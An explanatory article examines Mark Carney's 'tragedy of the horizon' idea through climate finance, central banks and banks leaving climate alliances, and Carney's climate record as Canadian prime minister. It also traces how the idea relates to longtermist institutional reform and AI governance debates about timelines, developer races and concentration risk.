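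A policy that benefits a country as a whole can also fail because people who lose from it, such as coal miners or drivers, organise against it. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that these domestic conflicts explain climate policy better than free riding does, since governments often act or refuse to act regardless of what other countries do.

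Spending on disaster preparation is a cleaner test of short horizons, because the benefits stay within the country and free riding can't explain its neglect. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. This is decent evidence that political horizons are short, but it doesn't show how much of the failure to cut emissions they explain. My best guess from the evidence on distribution is a good deal less than Carney's phrase implies.

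### Leaving the climate networks

The US Federal Reserve left the NGFS, the central banks' climate network, on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) said the network's work had broadened to cover issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". The Board voted 5-0 to leave, with two abstentions (Yung, 2025, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*).

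This is Cochrane's objection about mandates almost word for word, and it includes no claim about the size of climate risk. The timing suggests that the Board may also have wanted to avoid a fight with the new administration, but the Board did not give that reason in its statement. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, announced its departure on 21 January, also citing its mandate (Mayer Brown, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw From the Network*, 2025). The Treasury's insurance office followed on 30 January, for an explicitly political reason. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) described the withdrawal as part of carrying out an executive order from Trump.

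The NGFS said it regretted but respected the Fed's decision, and pointed out that the Fed had never led one of its workstreams. The network still had 143 members and grew slightly over the rest of the year, so the retreat among central banks was largely American.

Commercial banks retreated more widely. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, set up in 2021 with UN backing, committed its members to align their lending and investment with net zero by 2050. It belonged to the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a wider coalition that Carney had helped launch as a UN envoy. ESG Dive reported that six large US banks left between late December 2024 and early January 2025, and that Canada's six largest followed before the end of January. In April the alliance dropped its requirement that banks strictly aim for the 1.5-degree limit. HSBC, Barclays and the Swiss bank UBS still left that summer.

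On 27 August the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) paused its activities and asked members to vote on replacing membership with guidance. The members voted on 3 October to end operations immediately.

When HSBC left the alliance, it kept its 2050 ambition and said in its *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) that the alliance had already helped banks establish their approach to targets. Barclays said that after so many departures, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition", as The Independent reported. Some US lawmakers had also alleged that membership broke antitrust rules, a reason for leaving that Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) gives but neither bank mentioned.

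Short horizons probably played some part, because a lawsuit or a hostile committee in Washington can hurt a bank this year, whereas the benefits of its climate targets come much later. But Barclays' reason for leaving was a commons problem. Each departure made membership less useful and more conspicuous for the banks that stayed, and a bank with a 50-year horizon would have faced the same pressure.

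Although banks could in principle have continued the work alone, TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reported three weeks after the vote that none of the banks it assessed had committed to end all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity. This was also a poor record for the years when the alliance was operating, so its closure may have changed less than campaigners feared.

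### Carney as prime minister

Carney became prime minister of Canada on 14 March 2025 and ended the consumer carbon charge on his first day, effective 1 April. He said the charge had become too divisive. It added C$80 per tonne of carbon dioxide to the price of fuels, and a published schedule would have raised it by C$15 a year to C$170 in 2030. The government returned most of the money to households as rebates. Carney kept the separate carbon price for industry.

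In November 2025 Carney signed a memorandum with Alberta, the province that produces most of Canada's oil. His government dropped a planned cap on oil and gas emissions, suspended clean electricity rules in the province and supported a new pipeline to the Pacific. Alberta agreed to a higher industrial carbon price and to work towards a large carbon capture project. Steven Guilbeault, a former environment minister, resigned from the cabinet the same day.

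Carney backed a specific west coast pipeline in July 2026. Djuric and Lum (2026) say in *Canadian PM backs West Coast pipeline in win for Alberta* that the project is meant to ease separatist tensions in Alberta as well as expand oil exports. Anderson (2026) argues in *Carney's expensive Alberta truce* that the public was always going to pay for it, even though an agreement required private capital. If Anderson is right, taxpayers will bear much of the transition risk that Carney once urged investors to examine.

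In June 2026 Carney said that Canada's emissions would be higher over the next few years than under the plan of his predecessor, Justin Trudeau, but that the old plan "was not sustainable over the long term". On 3 December he conceded that Canada would miss its 2030 target of cutting emissions by 40% to 45% from 2005 levels. It was on course to cut them by about a quarter.

Carney's replacement plan aims to double three things by 2050: the electricity supply, electricity's share of energy use and the economic output from each unit of energy (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Net-Zero Action Agenda to cut emissions*, 2026). Together these would cut emissions by up to two-thirds, and the government is relying on new technology for the rest. Federal investment in the clean grid would exceed C$115bn by 2041-42. The plan has at least one nearer goal, a 75% cut in methane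 from oil and gas by 2030, according to Windsor News Today's *Carney launches Net-Zero Action Agenda to address climate change* (2026). But the environment minister, Julie Dabrusin, would not say whether the government will set any new target for total emissions before 2050, according to Van Dyk's *Will Carney government ever set emissions reduction targets?* (2026).

The government's reasons are mostly about the present. In *Carney confirms Canada will miss 2030 climate targets*, Blanchfield (2026) quotes Carney saying that "the certainties of 2015 are long gone" and that the old plan relied too much on bans and regulations and too little on incentives. Households faced rising costs, Trump had started a trade war, and other countries wanted a reliable supplier of oil and gas during a transition that would take decades.

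Guilbeault said in an interview that the new policy rests on hope (Murray and Passafiume, 2026, *Climate plan based on 'hope and a prayer'*). Rick Smith, president of the Canadian Climate Institute, supported the focus on clean electricity but told Blanchfield that Carney now needs a credible path to 2050, which the 2030 and 2035 targets were supposed to provide. Keith Stewart of Greenpeace Canada objected to the expansion of fossil fuels itself, and to a law that the House of Commons passed on the same day to speed up approval of major projects.

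Arithmetic supports Smith's concern. If emissions in 2030 are 75% of their 2005 level, Canada must cut 3.75 percentage points a year to reach zero by 2050. If it had met its 2030 target, it would have needed to cut between 2.75 and 3 points a year. Today's ministers will also probably have left office long before 2050, so voters have little chance to hold them to that goal.

There is also a serious long-term argument for milder climate policy, because a strict policy that the next government repeals may achieve less than a milder one that lasts. Suppose one plan would cut emissions by 40% but has a 30% chance of surviving, while another would cut them by 25% and has an 80% chance. If a repealed plan achieves nothing, the expected cuts are 12% and 20%. McLaughlin (2026), in *'Forward guidance' on Canadian climate targets*, defends Carney's change of course on similar grounds, as more realistic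 and durable. Without interim targets, however, it will take years to distinguish a durable plan from a postponed one.

The carbon charge shows how fragile political commitments are. Its rising schedule gave businesses and households the kind of predictable path Carney had recommended at Lloyd's, but a new prime minister ended it in an afternoon. Investors now have reason to doubt the next schedule. That doubt also weakens disclosure, which works only if people expect the policy to last.

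None of this refutes Carney's 2015 argument. He may have been right about the tragedy of the horizon and still given way to it once he had an election to win, or he may sincerely believe that his slower plan will last longer. His record suggests that understanding the problem isn't enough to overcome it. But we can't infer from that record how much of the retreat came from a short horizon, because Alberta's interests, the cost of living and the trade war would have pushed a more far-sighted prime minister in the same direction.

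## Use of the idea in longtermism and AI governance

Carney's phrase is rarely used outside discussions of climate change. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, often complain about short-termism, as do people who work on AI. But the clearest longtermist use of his speech is a single chapter about climate, and no prominent work on AI governance appears to use his phrase. Most of the arguments that resemble his seem to have developed independently.

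### Where the phrase appears

*The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) is a collection of essays compiled for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on protecting future generations. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, opens his chapter on insurance with Carney's speech at Lloyd's. He recalls that Carney called climate change the "Tragedy of the Horizon" and quotes the definition almost in full. He also misquotes Carney's warning that "it may already be too late" as "it will already be too late", which makes Carney sound more certain than he was.

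Browne then extends the argument from decades to centuries. Extreme weather caused losses of about $340bn in 2017, over half of them uninsured, and he expects such costs to look tiny when measured over centuries. He argues that without intervention, climate change will become "an existential issue for the global economy and human societies". To explain why governments neglect such risks, he cites *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. Senior politicians told Ord that they were deeply concerned about the greatest risks but felt that dealing with them was "above my pay grade".

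In his foreword to the collection, Ord asks readers to look "beyond the news cycle, the election cycle, the business cycle", which is close to Carney's list. The similarity is weak evidence that Ord borrowed from Carney, because political scientists were already writing about electoral short-termism in the 1970s. A title like Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* is also weak evidence of Carney's influence, because the phrase "tragedy of the commons" is much older than his speech.

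The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson uses a variant, "the tragedy of the time horizon", in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Tragedy of the Time Horizon*. He credits it to people who study climate change, and takes it to mean that "we don't care enough about those future people". Carney instead blamed incentives and mandates, which can stop people from acting even when they care a great deal.

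### Incentives and moral weight

In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) set out the standard case for longtermism, which is that people in the far future matter morally, there may be a vast number of them, and we can predictably affect how their lives go. They suggest that a person's welfare arguably counts the same whether that person lives now or in a million years, and they cite a fairly conservative estimate of 10,000 future people for each person alive today.

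Carney's argument requires much less than the longtermist view that future people count equally. Even an official who gives people in 2100 only half the weight of people today should spend 100 to spare them harm worth 1,000, but a ten-year mandate would exclude that benefit. Someone can therefore reject the longtermist view and still want a longer mandate. A central banker may also believe that future people count equally but have no legal power to help them.

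The two positions also differ in time scale. Barrett and Schmidt note that climate policy often focuses on the next century, although 20% to 35% of the carbon dioxide emitted today can remain in the air for thousands of years longer. An institution that planned a century ahead would answer most of Carney's complaint, but to a longtermist it would still ignore nearly everyone its decisions might affect.

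Some evidence counts against Robinson's diagnosis. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* cites research by Shane Frederick on why people value future lives less than present ones. Much of the difference came from doubt about whether the future people would exist or benefit, and it disappeared once Frederick controlled for that doubt. If this result holds widely, better information and firmer commitments may do more good than moral persuasion.

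### Why governments look only a few years ahead

*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by John and MacAskill, gives the most detailed longtermist account of political horizons. It does not cite Carney, but it puts the horizon of elected officials at 2 to 5 years, a figure he did not give in his speech at Lloyd's.

John and MacAskill attribute political short-termism partly to ignorance. Politicians cannot be sure what a policy will do in thirty years, so it is rational to give its promised benefits less weight. But politicians also overreact to vivid risks and rely too much on the recent past. John and MacAskill suggest that some governments may have assumed Covid would behave like earlier coronaviruses instead of looking at how fast it was spreading.

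Motives matter too, because politicians are impatient and favour people they know, all of whom are alive now. Finally, institutions can stop even a well-informed politician who cares about the future from acting on that concern. Elections reward quick and visible benefits, and official estimates of a law's cost often cover a decade or less. Governments also struggle to bind their successors, as Carney's cancellation of the consumer carbon charge shows, so voters have reason to distrust a promise that takes decades to keep.

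Carney attributes the problem almost entirely to institutions. The wider list of causes is probably closer to the truth, because elections alone can't explain the pattern. González-Ricoy notes that democracies all hold elections but differ greatly in how much debt they build up, how much they spend on education and how well they preserve forests.

### Giving future people a voice

Carney wanted markets to price distant losses. People who are not yet born can't trade in markets or vote, so John and MacAskill propose changes to government itself:

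| Proposal | How it would work | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes inside government | Publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy | US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995 |
| Futures assembly | 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot for about two years, advise on behalf of future generations | Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016 with a broader remit |
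| Posterity impact statements | Legislators publish the long-term effects of their bills, and might have to insure against expected damage | Environmental impact assessments |
| Upper house for future generations | Members, mostly chosen by lot, must approve every law | None |

Members of the upper house would receive pensions that depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later. In one version, a later house sets the pensions of an earlier one, knowing that its successors will judge that decision in turn. This works like the chain of building owners who each care about the next sale price, and it has the same weakness. If members expect a future government to abolish the house, they have little reason to care what a later house would think.

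Israel created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could delay harmful bills, but abolished the office after one term. Hungary created one in 2008 who could suspend administrative orders, then downgraded the office in 2012. In a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan describe the resulting dilemma, in which governments quickly get rid of strong institutions for the future and tolerate only those too weak to change much. They therefore recommend starting with an informal group of British parliamentarians. Such a group had 75 members by the time *The Long View* appeared. John and MacAskill also favour modest reforms first, and call the upper house speculative.

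Independence from voters doesn't guarantee foresight. González-Ricoy lists central banks among the bodies that governments shield from elections, yet Carney complained that their mandates keep their horizons short. In survey experiments cited by González-Ricoy, handing decisions to independent bodies did not raise public support for long-term investment, while rules that constrain politicians were more effective.

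Legitimacy is a harder problem, because the unborn can't say whether a commissioner speaks for them or dismiss one who doesn't. González-Ricoy quotes the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that officials might find future generations "a convenient and self-righteous way to avoid their duties to contemporaries". People alive today may also vote against longtermist policies.

Barrett and Schmidt offer several replies. The best is that preventing extinction also protects people alive today, so a government can justify it to present voters. This argument supports spending on pandemic defences or AI safety, but gives much less support to a second chamber that can overrule elected representatives for the sake of people in the distant future. Barrett and Schmidt also discuss the idea that very high stakes could justify emergency powers, but warn that a permanent state of emergency invites abuse.

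### When danger itself shortens the horizon

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) traces short-termism to the risk of extinction. A parent who may die next year can still care about the year 2126, because grandchildren may be alive then. Extinction would kill the grandchildren too, so the risk of it weakens this reason to care about the distant future. In the paper's economic model, a higher risk of extinction therefore raises the discount rate and makes long-term investments less attractive. The paper concludes that people have less incentive to prevent extinction when the risk of it is higher.

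Future benefits count for less when extinction is possible, because there may be no one left to receive them. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving for 100 years, so a benefit in year 100 keeps about 90% of its weight. If the chance is 1% a year, the benefit keeps only about 37%. This discounting does not depend on anyone being biased or bound by a mandate.

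The weight of year 100 is only part of the incentive, though, because a greater danger also leaves more risk to prevent. Suppose a society cares only about how many more years it will survive, and can eliminate the risk for one year, after which it returns. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the society expects to survive 999 more years, and eliminating this year's risk raises that to 1,000. If the risk is 1% a year, eliminating this year's risk raises the figure from 99 to 100. The gain is one year in both cases, so the more endangered society has exactly as much reason to act as the safer one.

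A government that counts only the next ten years would respond more strongly to the greater danger. It would gain about 35 days of expected survival at the higher risk, compared with about 4 days at the lower one. The paradox is therefore more convincing for projects that take decades to produce benefits than for measures that reduce danger right away.

*The Paradox of Doom* recommends binding carbon prices, international coordination on AI safety and enforced weapons treaties. These measures could help, but a society that has already lost interest in the future may not adopt them. Such a society would be easier to persuade by stressing how much safer the measures would make it next year.

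### Is AI beyond the horizon?

Carney's argument applies to AI only if the danger lies beyond the time frames of the people who could prevent it. Forecasts differ on whether it does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A government elected in 2026 could still be in office then, and even credit ratings could reflect such a change.

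In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also published by Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That is more than 13 years away, beyond the roughly ten-year horizon Carney gave for financial stability. But Erdil saw about a 20% chance that AI would start improving itself rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029. A regulator who looked only at the median would miss this possibility, which is far too likely to ignore given that insurers have to prepare for 1-in-200 losses.

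Both forecasts are only about when AI might become very capable. Any harm could come later or not at all. Still, if Patel is right, politicians can't excuse inaction by saying that the problem belongs to their successors.

If Patel's forecast is right, the bigger difficulty is speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human institutions would not speed up to match. A government with a four-year term would face forty years' worth of change. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank CFG, also contrasts rapid change in AI with regulation that takes years.

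The EU's AI Act shows how slowly a law can take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026. At the same pace, a law proposed in December 2026 would reach that stage in the spring of 2032, after Patel's date. Even politicians who look far enough ahead may therefore start too late.

### Racing with open eyes

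Competition can also produce a tragedy among people who see the danger clearly. Suppose two AI developers can each be cautious or race. A developer that races takes 80 from a cautious rival, but each one that races adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which both developers would lose 1,000 each.

If only one developer races, it gains 80 and bears an expected loss of 50, so it comes out 30 ahead. Its cautious rival loses 80 and bears the same expected loss, so it ends up 130 behind. If the rival also races, it recovers the 80 but adds another 50 to everyone's expected loss, which leaves it 100 behind. Each developer therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up 100 worse off than if they had agreed to be cautious. The result would be the same even if the disaster were due next month.

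*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this kind of argument about AI, concluding that leading developers seem to recognise catastrophic risks but keep developing AI because of competitive pressure. Short horizons make the race worse because falling behind looks more certain and immediate than disaster. But a longer horizon alone would not end the race, because the developers are more like herders overgrazing a shared pasture than like the central bankers in Carney's speech. They need an agreement that each can trust the others to keep.

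### The case against long-range AI policy

Some critics think AI policy already looks too far ahead. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) accused longtermists of wanting the opposite of the EU's AI Act and of preferring to discuss hypothetical extinction over regulating the AI that hospitals and employers use today. This criticism goes too far, because the Act as adopted covers both hiring software and the most powerful general-purpose models, so lawmakers did not have to choose between them. Brauner and Chan (2023) had already argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking extinction seriously is no reason to neglect present harms.

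Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a more careful objection. They take long-term risks seriously, but think that governance suffers when superintelligence gets outsized attention. Their concern is reasonable, because officials have limited time for AI and it is easier to hold a company responsible for harm that has already happened. However, if Patel's date is even roughly right, superintelligence is no longer distant, and the disagreement is about how likely it is.

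In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view of AI behind such forecasts. They compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species, and expect its effects to spread over decades as people and organisations adapt. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society more exposed if one of them failed.

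Narayanan and Kapoor have a good point about adoption, since an AI that matches every expert in 2030 will not immediately replace them all. Slow adoption is less reassuring about catastrophe, because a dangerous pathogen or an AI that speeds up AI research could cause one before hospitals and law firms change how they work.

Carney's remarks on AI as prime minister are closer to the worry about concentration than to his own 2015 argument. In June 2026 he warned about relying on a few AI models. If thousands of firms depend on the same model, a fault in it can hit all of them at once, much as a sudden fall in fossil fuel prices would hit many investors. But this danger already exists, so seeing it doesn't require a long horizon. Carney does not appear to have applied the tragedy of the horizon to AI, either in that warning or in connection with Canada's AI strategy.
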